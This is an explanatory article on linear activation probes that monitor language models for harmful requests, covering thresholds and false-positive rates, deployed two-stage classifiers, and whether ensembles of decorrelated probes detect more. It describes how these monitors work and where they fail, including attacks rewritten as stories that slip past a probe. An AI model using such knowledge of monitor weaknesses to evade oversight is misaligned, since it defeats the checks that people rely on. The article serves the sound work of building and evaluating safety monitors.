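# Ensembles of decorrelated linear probes: whether they detect more harm than one probe, and what cosine similarity and effective rank say about them

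## What does a linear probe do, and why is it judged at a low false-positive rate?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes as input a list of numbers a language model computes internally while processing text. It turns the list into a single score, such as how likely the text is to be a harmful request. AI companies use probes to monitor their models because the model has already computed these numbers, so a probe adds almost no computation. An ensemble is a set of probes whose scores a detector combines. Some researchers train the probes on the same internal numbers with a penalty for being similar, hoping that one probe will catch what another misses. Judging whether this works requires knowing which of a probe's errors matter most when harmful requests are rare.

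### From activations to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its activations has 8,192 entries. A linear probe holds one weight for every entry, plus a constant. With *h* for the activation, *w* for the weights and *b* for the constant, the score is

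*s* = *w* · *h* + *b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score rises the further an activation lies along it. The probe direction is the weight vector scaled to length one. Differences at right angles to that direction don't affect the score, so a harmful and a benign text get the same score if their activations differ only in this way.

The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression. Training starts from texts that people or another model have labelled harmful (*y* = 1) or benign (*y* = 0). The sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts each score into the probe's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the text is harmful. The cross-entropy loss is −log *p* for a harmful text and −log(1 − *p*) for a benign one, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Each training step leaves the language model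 unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*h*. If a harmful text gets *p* = 0.2, the step adds 0.8 times its activation to the weights, multiplied by a small step size, so similar activations will score higher. A benign text with the same estimate subtracts 0.2 times its activation, multiplied by the same step size. Texts that the probe already classifies correctly and with confidence barely change the weights.

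The probe scores each token, but the label usually applies to the whole text, so the token scores must be combined into one. The simplest way is to take their mean. Because the score is linear, this gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so training needs only one vector per text. The mean works badly when the harmful part is short and the text is long. A passage of 100 tokens whose scores are 5 points higher than normal raises the mean of a 10,000-token text by only 0.05 points.

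Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a moving average to deal with this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study. Their probe averages each token's score with the running value so far, and the text's final score is the highest value this average reaches. A short burst of harmful content can then raise the score however much harmless text surrounds it, but a long benign text also has more chances to produce a stray peak. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google measured both effects on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe with mean scoring missed 99% of the cyberattack requests placed in very long prompts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of long benign prompts. A probe with a moving average missed less than 2% of the requests but wrongly flagged almost 14% of the benign prompts.

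In other designs, the weight of each token depends on the text. A softmax probe gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and an attention probe learns a second vector that sets the weights. Both still score each token by a weighted sum, but neither is strictly linear over the whole text. Several of the best published results for "probes" come from these designs rather than from strictly linear ones.

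### Thresholds, false alarms and rare harm

A detector turns a score into a decision by flagging every text that scores above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts it flags, and recall is the share of harmful texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In 2026, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin of the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5, openly accepting that they would block more benign requests in exchange for missing fewer dangerous ones.

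To compare two detectors fairly, evaluators fix the FPR and compare recall. For recall at 1% FPR, they set the threshold at the score that only 1% of benign test texts exceed, then calculate the fraction of harmful texts that score above it.

When harm is rare, even a detector with a 1% FPR raises far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, so that a million requests contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 benign ones. At 1% FPR the detector raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 per true detection if it catches every harmful request. At 0.1% FPR the ratio is about 10. If the detector catches only half of the harmful requests, these ratios double to about 200 and 20. In general, the number of false alarms per detection at this base rate is about 10,000 × FPR ÷ recall, so better recall cannot bring it below about 100 while the FPR stays at 1%.

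Many papers instead emphasize AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC weights every benign text equally, whereas recall at 1% FPR depends on the scores of the highest-scoring 1% of benign texts. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still give a few benign texts some of its highest scores, which can lower its recall at 1% FPR.

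A simple model shows how much AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate (FPR) can differ. Suppose the scores of harmful and benign texts follow bell curves of equal width, with means separated by *d* standard deviations. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2) and recall is Φ(*d* − *z*), where *z* is the number of standard deviations between the benign mean and the threshold above it. The value of *z* is 2.33 for 1% FPR and 3.09 for 0.1%.

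| AUROC | Separation | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1.90 | 33% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 58% |

At an AUROC of 0.95, the average harmful text scores at the 1% FPR threshold, so the detector misses half of the harmful texts. Lowering the FPR to 0.1% removes nine in ten false alarms but also more than half of the detections, so in the example above the number of false alarms per detection falls from 200 to 45. It would fall to 20 if the detector kept all its detections.

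Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, and recall at a low false-positive rate can be lower than the bell-curve model predicts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier that had an AUROC of 0.94. The bell-curve model predicts 45% recall at 1% FPR for that AUROC, but the measured recall was 30%.

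Recall at a low FPR is noisy. With 1,000 benign test texts, the ten highest scores determine the 1% threshold, and a single text determines the 0.1% threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered recall at one FPR too noisy for this reason, and ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs, so they averaged recall over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. This average is a sensible compromise for ranking methods, but an operator can't use it to work out how many attacks a given threshold will let through.

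### The high-stakes study

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most careful tests of probes outside their training data. Its probes target "high-stakes" interactions, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This category is wider than harmful intent and includes innocent requests for medical advice.

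GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote the training data. It first wrote pairs of situations that shared a setting but differed in stakes. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another class runs a composting project. It then wrote messages that a person in each situation might send, varying the language, length and tone. The researchers dropped texts with ambiguous stakes and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor", which left about 8,000 texts. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, a layer the researchers chose by cross-validation on the training data.

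They tested on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, chatbot conversations, tool-use records and attempts in several languages to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these as well. In a summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report 86.7% agreement between human annotators and those labels, compared with 77.6% among the annotators themselves.

The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the same job, with roughly a millionth of the compute. At 1% FPR, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes texts, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

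The researchers removed ambiguous texts from the test sets, which probably makes the probes look better than they would on live traffic. They also made each set half harmful and half benign. This doesn't affect recall or FPR, but it makes the share of correct alarms in the test a poor guide to the share in deployment. The smallest test set has only 86 texts, so 1% of its benign half is less than one text, and its recall at that rate is a very rough estimate. The attention and softmax probes performed best, with the plain mean probe slightly behind, so 43% is, if anything, a high starting point for a strictly linear probe.

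The probe wrongly rated a question about leaving through an emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes, but rated it as low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Jokes about serious matters sometimes lowered the score. More representative training data improved performance. With 32 labelled examples from the target dataset, the mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94, and with 256 it rose above 0.97. Some of a single probe's misses therefore come from its training texts, and adding more probes trained on the same texts would not obviously fix them.

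### Probes as a first filter

Developers have responded to the false-alarm problem by using the probe as a first stage. It screens everything at a lenient threshold and passes suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate classifier. A false alarm from the probe then uses some computing time but does not cause a refusal.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this arrangement on models of the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. Their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, except for the mean-scoring probe, which did worse than the smallest classifier they tried. Using the moving-average probe as the first of two stages reduced the computation needed for monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. They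 did not test direct attacks on the probes, so it is unclear how well the probes would work against an adversary who knew about them.

Anthropic's later system did face such attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, starting in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The system then combined the two scores almost equally and flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would have refused the full 5.5%. The two stages together used about one fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checks everything. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system and found one serious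 vulnerability.

Even so, 0.05% is not negligible at the base rate used earlier. A million requests would produce 500 refusals, and at most 100 of them could be correct.

Google arrived at a similar arrangement with a more complex probe. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds using a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. By that measure, the plain linear probe with mean scoring had an error of 6.2% on the test data. The probe they selected had an error of 2.6%, close to the 2.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash working as a prompted classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest. Sending the 8% of cases where this probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower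 error than either achieved alone, although the error bars are wide. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but the selected probe still missed 42% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

The use of probes has continued to spread. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes to detect cybersecurity misuse and said the company might start blocking malicious traffic in real time.

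In all of these systems, the second check comes from another neural network. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that averaging their probe with a small external classifier worked better than either alone, and better than averaging two external classifiers. They attribute the gain to the probe and the classifier making different mistakes, since their rankings of attempted attacks were less similar than those of two external classifiers. A second linear probe would need far less computation than a second network, about one multiplication per activation entry for each token, but it would use exactly the same activations as the first probe. Would more probes on those activations catch more harmful requests at the same false-positive rate, or would they mostly make the same mistakes?

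## How are several probes made to differ from one another?

Training a second linear probe on the same activations and labels usually reproduces the first, because under ordinary conditions training converges to the same solution from any random start. Researchers have to change the loss, the data, the labels or the layer to get probes that differ.

### Why repeated training gives the same probe

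Probe training usually includes an L2 penalty, a small constant times the squared length of the weight vector, which stops the weights from growing without limit. *Greedy Sparsity-Constrained Optimization* (2012) gives the standard result that logistic regression with this penalty has a unique minimum. To see why, suppose two different weight vectors, *w*₁ and *w*₂, both had the lowest possible total loss. Cross-entropy is convex, so its value at the midpoint between them is at most the average of its values at *w*₁ and *w*₂. The squared length of the midpoint is smaller than the average of their squared lengths by ‖*w*₁ − *w*₂‖²/4. The midpoint would therefore have a lower total loss than *w*₁ and *w*₂, which is a contradiction.

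The argument fails without the L2 penalty. If an activation has 8,192 entries and there are fewer training texts than that, many weight vectors fit the data equally well, because adding a vector at right angles to every training activation doesn't change the training scores. But Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, the weights keep growing while their direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. This limit is the same for any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size, as *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes, but the direction approaches it extremely slowly. Two probes whose training stops early can therefore still differ, because each keeps traces of its random starting weights, which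 contain no information about harm.

Random starts made little difference when Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, retrained a linear classifier on the frozen internal features of an image network that detects tumours in tissue samples. Its accuracy on images from unfamiliar hospitals was 68.4% and varied by only about 0.1 points across six random seeds.

### The orthogonality penalty

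The most direct remedy is to train *N* probes together and add a term to the loss that grows as their directions align. With *Lᵢ* for the prediction loss of probe *i* and *uᵢ* for its direction, the total is

total loss = mean of *Lᵢ* over the *N* probes + *λ* × mean of |*uᵢ* · *uⱼ*| over all pairs

The inner product *uᵢ* · *uⱼ* is the cosine similarity of the two directions, and ten probes form 45 pairs. The absolute value is there because a probe pointing the opposite way contains the same information with the sign reversed.

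Each training step scores the same batch of activations with every probe and corrects each probe's weights in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*h*, where *y* is the label, *p* is that probe's predicted probability and *h* is the activation. The step also computes the cosine similarity *c* of every pair of probes, whose directions are the unit vectors *u*₁ and *u*₂. If *c* is positive, the penalty subtracts a small multiple of *u*₂ − *c* *u*₁, the part of *u*₂ perpendicular to *u*₁, from the first probe's weights. It changes the second probe's weights in the same way, with *u*₁ and *u*₂ swapped. This turns the two directions apart and hardly changes the lengths of the weight vectors.

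The size of the turn is proportional to √(1 − *c*²), so the penalty is weakest when the probes are most alike. The factor is 0.60 at a cosine similarity of 0.8 but only 0.14 at 0.99. It is zero for identical probes, so probes that start from the same weights never separate. Different random starts are therefore necessary, although they have no effect without the penalty. Some versions of the penalty square the cosine similarity, so the push fades as the directions approach right angles. With the absolute value, the push continues until the cosine similarity reaches zero.

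The constant *λ* sets the weight of the orthogonality penalty relative to the prediction loss. Turning two identical probes apart by a small angle raises the prediction loss and lowers the orthogonality penalty, and both changes grow with the square of the angle. With an L2 penalty, there is a value of *λ* below which the rise in prediction loss is always larger, so the probes stay identical and the orthogonality penalty has no effect. Above that value, they separate first along dimensions in which the training activations vary little, because turning there raises the prediction loss least. A very large *λ* brings every cosine similarity close to zero, even if this makes the probes much less accurate.

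The two terms conflict because all the probes have the same labels. Minimizing prediction loss alone would bring every probe to the same optimum, so if the probes must differ, at most one can stay there. Prediction loss for the others rises only slightly if many directions separate harmful from benign texts almost equally well, but rises a lot if only one does.

### A shared part and a private part

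A simple picture helps to show what a given cosine similarity means. Suppose every pair of probes in an ensemble has the same cosine similarity *c*, between 0 and 1. Each direction can then be written as

*uᵢ* = √*c* × *s* + √(1 − *c*) × *pᵢ*

where *s* is a direction common to all the probes and *pᵢ* belongs to probe *i* alone. All of these component directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. When two probes are multiplied together only the shared parts contribute, and they give √*c* × √*c* = *c*. At a cosine similarity of 0.65, the shared part has length 0.81 and the private part 0.59. The private part is almost three quarters as long as the shared one, even though 0.65 sounds like a high degree of agreement.

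The picture also gives a rough estimate of how much worse each probe gets when the probes are made to differ. The estimate assumes that a single direction holds all the difference between harmful and benign texts, that activations within each class vary equally in every direction, and that ten probes spread evenly around the best direction. Each probe's separation between harmful and benign texts is then multiplied by √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/10). This is slightly more than √*c*, because the parts that the ten probes don't share do not quite average to zero. The table starts from a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, which catches 50% of harmful texts at 1% FPR in the bell-curve model.

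| Cosine similarity | Shared part | Private part | Recall of each probe alone at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 46% |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6% |

Real activations vary far more along some dimensions than others, so training can often satisfy the penalty more easily than this. For example, one entry of the activation might have the same value for every text. If two identical probes of length one give this entry no weight, changing its weight to +1 in one probe and −1 in the other lowers their cosine similarity from 1 to 0. Each probe's scores shift only by a constant, which its own constant *b* can absorb, so the two probes still flag exactly the same texts. Teney and colleagues showed in a 2022 paper that models can satisfy the penalty and still make identical predictions on every natural input. For linear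 classifiers, they solved this by projecting the weights onto the main directions in which the data vary before computing the cosine similarity.

### Diverse classifiers on frozen features

The penalty originated in research on image classifiers that learn shortcuts. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) built images from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training images, all four tiles predicted the label. They trained 32 small neural networks from different random seeds, and all of them relied on the handwritten digit. When only one of the other tiles predicted the label, the networks were about 50% accurate, no better than chance.

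The researchers then penalised similarity between the networks' input gradients, which measure how fast the score changes with each entry of the input. With this penalty, the collection included networks that used the other tiles. The best of these reached 82% on house numbers, 69% on clothing and 61% on vehicles. For a linear classifier, the input gradient is the weight vector, so the same penalty acts on probe directions.

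Teney and colleagues wanted a range of candidates from which someone with additional information could choose one, and stressed that they were not building an ensemble. Combining all 64 classifiers in a collection did not reliably help. The penalty raised the combined accuracy from 63.1% to 66.1% on photographs of human activities, but left it at 84.6% when they trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches and tested on art paintings.

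The 2022 paper comes closer to an ensemble of probes because it applied a squared-cosine penalty to linear classifiers on the frozen tumour-detection features. In sets of twelve classifiers, the best one's accuracy on data from unfamiliar hospitals rose from 68.4% to 74.6%, and to 81.6% with the projection onto the main directions of variation. The gains levelled off at 10 to 14 classifiers, close to the researchers' estimate of about 12 dimensions in the data.

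This is good evidence that frozen features can contain useful information that standard training ignores. But the penalty also produced classifiers that did worse than the ordinary one, and accuracy on familiar hospitals did not show which classifiers were better. The researchers picked the best one using labels from the test hospitals. They found that labelling 1% of those images would have been enough, but developers of a harm detector cannot label examples of attacks that nobody has seen yet.

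The more recent *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) does combine the classifiers. It trains an ensemble on frozen features, and each member classifies an input by its distance from learned reference points. It penalizes similarity between members and trains each one on a different random sample of the training data.

### Different training data

Training probes on different data makes them differ without a penalty on their similarity. One way is to give each probe a bootstrap sample, which is as large as the training set but drawn with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of the texts on average. Separate subsets with no texts in common make the probes differ more. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten probes on 500 separate samples each and measured an average cosine similarity of 0.25, which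 corresponds to a shared part of length 0.50 and a private part of length 0.87 in each unit-length probe. The differences must come from the samples, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one minimum for each subset. This rules out the paper's suggestion that the probes partly settled in different local minima.

If the subsets come from the same population, their optimal probes become more similar as the subsets grow, and the cosine similarity between them rises towards 1. Random splitting therefore makes the probes differ largely because each has too little data to determine its direction precisely. Splitting by language or type of attack would leave lasting differences, because the probes would have different optima even with unlimited data.

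### Removing one direction at a time

Iterative nullspace projection produces directions at exact right angles. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed it to erase information such as gender from the vectors that represent words, but the classifiers trained along the way form a set of probes. Applied to activations, it works as follows:

1. Train a probe and scale its weights to length one, which gives the direction *u*₁.
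2. Replace every activation *h* with *h* − (*u*₁ · *h*)*u*₁, which removes its component along *u*₁.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, remove its direction as well, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

The right angles arise because each training step adds a multiple of an activation to the weights or subtracts one, and the changed activations have no component along *u*₁. Weights that start at zero therefore never gain one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for any convex loss when training starts from zero and uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. A random start would leave some weight along *u*₁, although an L2 penalty would shrink it to zero. The finished probes can score the original activations directly, because a weight vector at right angles to *u*₁ gives the same score whether or not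 that component is present.

In one test of repeated projection, a linear classifier at first separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, although a small neural network could still tell the words apart 85.0% of the time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the two class means, protects about as well against linear classifiers as those 35 rounds, so the number of rounds doesn't show that gender occupied 35 independent directions. A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection is enough. A linear classifier can improve on a constant prediction only if the class means differ, and this projection makes them equal.

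Removing a trained probe's direction usually leaves part of the difference between the class means, because the probe gives less weight to noisy dimensions and so doesn't point along that difference. For example, suppose activations have two entries and the class means differ by 2 in both. The noise is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 2 in the second. The best linear probe weights the entries 4 to 1 and has an AUROC of 0.94. After step 2 removes its direction, a second probe still reaches 0.70, even though the first already combined both entries optimally. A later probe can therefore beat guessing without having found a new sign of harm.

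The method also treats the probes unequally. The first is an ordinary probe with its full accuracy, while each later one can use only what the earlier ones left. The orthogonality penalty can instead spread the loss of accuracy across all the probes.

### Different targets for different probes

Accuracy and diversity need not conflict if each probe has to detect only some of the harmful tokens. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a detector of this kind, which flags a token if any of its probes does. The main version has sixteen probes. During training, no probe should flag a benign token, but each harmful token is assigned to a single probe, and the others incur no loss for missing it. One probe can therefore specialise in weapons, for example, and another in fraud. The uniqueness argument no longer applies, because the best weights for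 each probe depend on which tokens the others cover. Different starting weights can then lead to different final sets of probes.

A second way is to train one probe for each category of harm. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, did this for toxic language and added a cosine penalty. Their aim was to make the language model GPT-2 Large write less toxic text, so they report no recall or false-positive rates for harmful inputs. They used about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, which human raters had labelled for insults, identity-based hate, obscenity and threats. A fifth probe covered toxic comments that fitted none of these categories. The loss was

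total loss = classification loss + 0.01 × sum of |*uᵢ* · *uⱼ*| over all pairs

Five probes have ten pairs, so this equals a weight of 0.1 on the mean.

The penalty lowered the average cosine similarity between probes from 0.36 to 0.25, while classification accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The effect varied widely between pairs of probes. Similarity fell from 0.18 to 0.01 for the threat and obscenity probes, but only from 0.76 to 0.71 for the insult and obscenity probes, probably because many comments are both insulting and obscene. Wehner and Fritz found the same average of 0.25 for probes that all had the same task and no penalty, so average similarity alone does not show whether probes detect different kinds of harm.

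At each step of text generation, the method compares the model's average activation with the five directions, picks the most similar direction, and subtracts a multiple of it from the activation that determines the next token. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, this lowered an automated toxicity score from 0.415 to 0.089, while a single probe lowered it to 0.224. The benefit was largest for the rarer categories. Even with a fixed multiplier, the separate probes lowered the score on threat-related prompts to 0.148, compared with 0.313 for a single probe. For obscenity, the scores were closer, at 0.213 and 0.236. Only 478 of the training comments contained threats, so a single probe learned mostly from other kinds of toxicity.

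The penalty contributed almost nothing to this result, because the category labels had already made the probes different enough for this purpose. Cho and colleagues removed the components of their method one after another. The toxicity score rose to 0.140 when they fixed the size of the subtraction instead of adjusting it at each step. It stayed at 0.140 when they also removed the cosine penalty, and rose to 0.274 when they then removed the fifth probe.

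### Different layers

Probes can also differ by reading different layers. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built such an ensemble to detect statements that a language model believes to be false. They trained a separate linear probe at each of six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, then averaged the probes whose training loss was below 0.6. This threshold excludes probes that do little better than guessing, since always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

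These probes need no penalty, because each has different inputs. The cosine similarity between them is hard to interpret, because the same entry of an activation may play different roles at different depths. Averaging their raw scores gives one weighted sum over the entries of all six activations. A single linear probe that reads the six layers together could compute the same sum. Anthropic's later system uses a single linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

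## When can a combination of linear probes catch what one probe cannot?

An ensemble can separate texts that no single linear probe can if it uses the maximum rule, which flags a text when any one probe's score exceeds that probe's threshold. Under the averaging rule, the ensemble's score is the mean of its probes' scores, and some single probe can always match it.

### An average of linear probes is a linear probe

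Suppose *N* probes read the same activation *h*, and probe *i* has weights *wᵢ* and constant *bᵢ*. Their mean score is

(1/*N*) Σ (*wᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*) = ((1/*N*) Σ *wᵢ*) · *h* + (1/*N*) Σ *bᵢ*

= *w̄* · *h* + *b̄*

The second line is the score of a single probe whose weights and constant are the averages of those in the ensemble. This probe gives every text the same score as the ensemble, so it has the same recall at every false-positive rate. If the ensemble gives some probes more weight than others, it still equals a single probe, but a different one.

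The proof applies only to averaging raw scores. A detector that converts each score into a probability with a sigmoid before averaging is not linear. When a score s is strongly negative, its sigmoid is close to eˢ, so if all the scores are strongly negative, the largest contributes most to the average, which then behaves more like the maximum rule. Averaging the peak scores of several moving-average probes isn't linear either, because each probe may peak at a different token.

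*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) drew a practical conclusion from this linearity. It examines Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that looks for a direction separating true from false answers without labels. CCS turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. It then looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two statements add up to about 1, with one of them close to 0.

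Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by running it repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to all earlier ones. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, so at least 20 mutually orthogonal probes had similar accuracy.

A reader asked whether an ensemble of these 20 probes would be much better than the best one, since orthogonal probes should use roughly uncorrelated information. Roger expected little gain, and none over a probe trained with labels. A weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, so logistic regression would have found any sum that classified the texts better. Roger did not test the ensemble.

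The argument is strongest for cross-entropy loss on the training texts, which logistic regression minimises. It is weaker for recall at a low FPR, because the probe with the lowest cross-entropy may not have the highest recall at 0.5% FPR. It also doesn't rule out a gain over a single CCS probe, because CCS is trained without labels and won't necessarily find the most accurate direction.

Probes at right angles can have identical scores. In an example Roger gave in the discussion below the post, every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe that uses only the first entry classifies every statement correctly, and so does one that uses only the second. Their directions are at right angles, but they give every statement the same score, so combining them adds nothing. In the real activations, removing the direction between the two class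 means cut accuracy to about 50%, which suggests that the 20 probes were all picking up parts of one difference.

### What changes when training data are finite

Another reader replied to Roger that an ensemble would often do better on test texts because the errors of different probes partly cancel. This is compatible with Roger's argument, since logistic regression finds the best weights for the training texts, and these differ from the best weights for new texts because the sample is finite.

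A trained probe can be far from the best possible one. If the activations of both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, no detector, linear or not, does better than linear discriminant analysis. Its weights are Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀), where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the class means. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the same calculation for probes that detect true statements and found them about as accurate as probes trained in other ways. For activations with 8,192 entries, however, Σ contains about 34 million separate variances and covariances. A few thousand texts cannot determine all of them precisely, so every trained probe differs somewhat from the best one.

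*Learning with ensembles* (Sollich and Krogh, 1995) calculates exactly how much an ensemble of linear models can recover. The models predict a number instead of a class, and the targets are a linear function of random inputs, plus noise. Each model has an L2 penalty and trains on a random part of the data. The results below apply the paper's formulas to a case with as many training examples as input dimensions and a noise variance of 0.2. In this case, a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

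- A single model with a weak L2 penalty of 0.05 overfits and has an error of 0.47.
- A single model with the best penalty, 0.2, has an error of 0.36.
- A very large ensemble of models with the weak penalty also reaches 0.36, if each leaves out a random 27% of the examples.

The ensemble therefore corrects its members' overfitting, but choosing a better regularization penalty for a single model corrects it equally well. If the penalty is already too strong, training the members on smaller samples does not help.

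Sollich and Krogh found one case in which an ensemble does better. When they added random noise to the training process, an average of ten models could beat the best single model trained with the same noise. Stopping probe training early leaves some noise of this kind, but longer training would also remove it.

A fair test of an averaged ensemble therefore compares it with a single probe trained on all the same texts, with a well-chosen penalty. Wehner and Fritz argued that the low cosine similarity between their ten probes justified training on separate subsets instead of the combined data. But the low similarity doesn't show which approach detects more, because much of the difference between the probes comes from the small subsets, and a single probe trained on all 5,000 samples would also have less estimation error.

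### How much averaging can gain

The gain depends on the score correlation *ρ*, which measures how much two probes' scores rise and fall together across texts of the same class. Suppose we have *N* equally good probes and rescale their scores so that each has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. We write *d* for the separation of each probe and assume that every pair has the same *ρ*.

Averaging leaves the gap between the class means at *d*. The variance of the average is the sum of *N* variances of 1 and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *ρ*, divided by *N*², which comes to (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*. Dividing the gap by the square root of this variance gives

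separation of the average = *d* × √(*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

The separation grows with √*N* if the scores are independent (*ρ* = 0) and stays the same if they are identical (*ρ* = 1). For any value in between, the gain levels off at 1/√*ρ* as *N* grows, because averaging cancels only the errors that the probes don't share.

The table applies the formula to probes with a separation of 3 at 0.5% FPR, where the threshold is 2.58 standard deviations above the benign mean.

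| Probes averaged | Recall at *ρ* = 0.9 | Recall at *ρ* = 0.65 | Recall at *ρ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| 16 | 72% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 72% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 72% | 87% | over 99.9% |

At a score correlation of 0.65, adding a second probe provides about half of the possible gain, and going from 16 probes to 128 adds only one percentage point.

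The correlation between two probes' scores has to be measured within one class, using only harmful or only benign texts. In a test set that is half harmful and half benign, both probes score most harmful texts higher than benign ones, which raises the correlation. If each probe's mean scores for the two classes are 3 within-class standard deviations apart, a correlation of 0.65 within each class becomes 0.89 over the mixed set. Even two probes with independent errors would have a correlation of 0.69 over that set.

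The average of the 128 probes in this calculation is itself a linear probe, so a single probe can reach 87% recall, and the original probe, with 66%, was not the best available. More generally, if two equally good probes have a score correlation below 1, their average beats both, so neither can be the best linear probe. The formula shows how far averaging can improve on mediocre probes, not on a well-trained one.

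The same reasoning applies to probes that a developer has pushed apart with an orthogonality penalty. In the earlier example of ten probes spread evenly around the best direction, the score correlation equals the cosine similarity *c*, so averaging multiplies the separation by √(10/(1 + 9*c*)). This exactly offsets the separation each probe lost by turning away from the best direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.65, averaging raises recall at 1% FPR from 34% for each probe to 50%. Comparing the ensemble with one of its members would therefore show a 16-point gain, even though the ensemble is no better than the ordinary probe.

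Real probes are not equally good, and then a plain average can do harm. Sorkin and Dai derived the general formula in 1994 for groups of people deciding together whether a signal is present, and Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, tested it on human groups. With the best weights, the squared separation of the group is

*N* × Var(*d*) / (1 − *ρ*) + *N* × *d̄*² / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

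where *d̄* and Var(*d*) are the mean and variance of the members' separations. The second term is the square of the earlier formula, and the first is what unequal weights can add.

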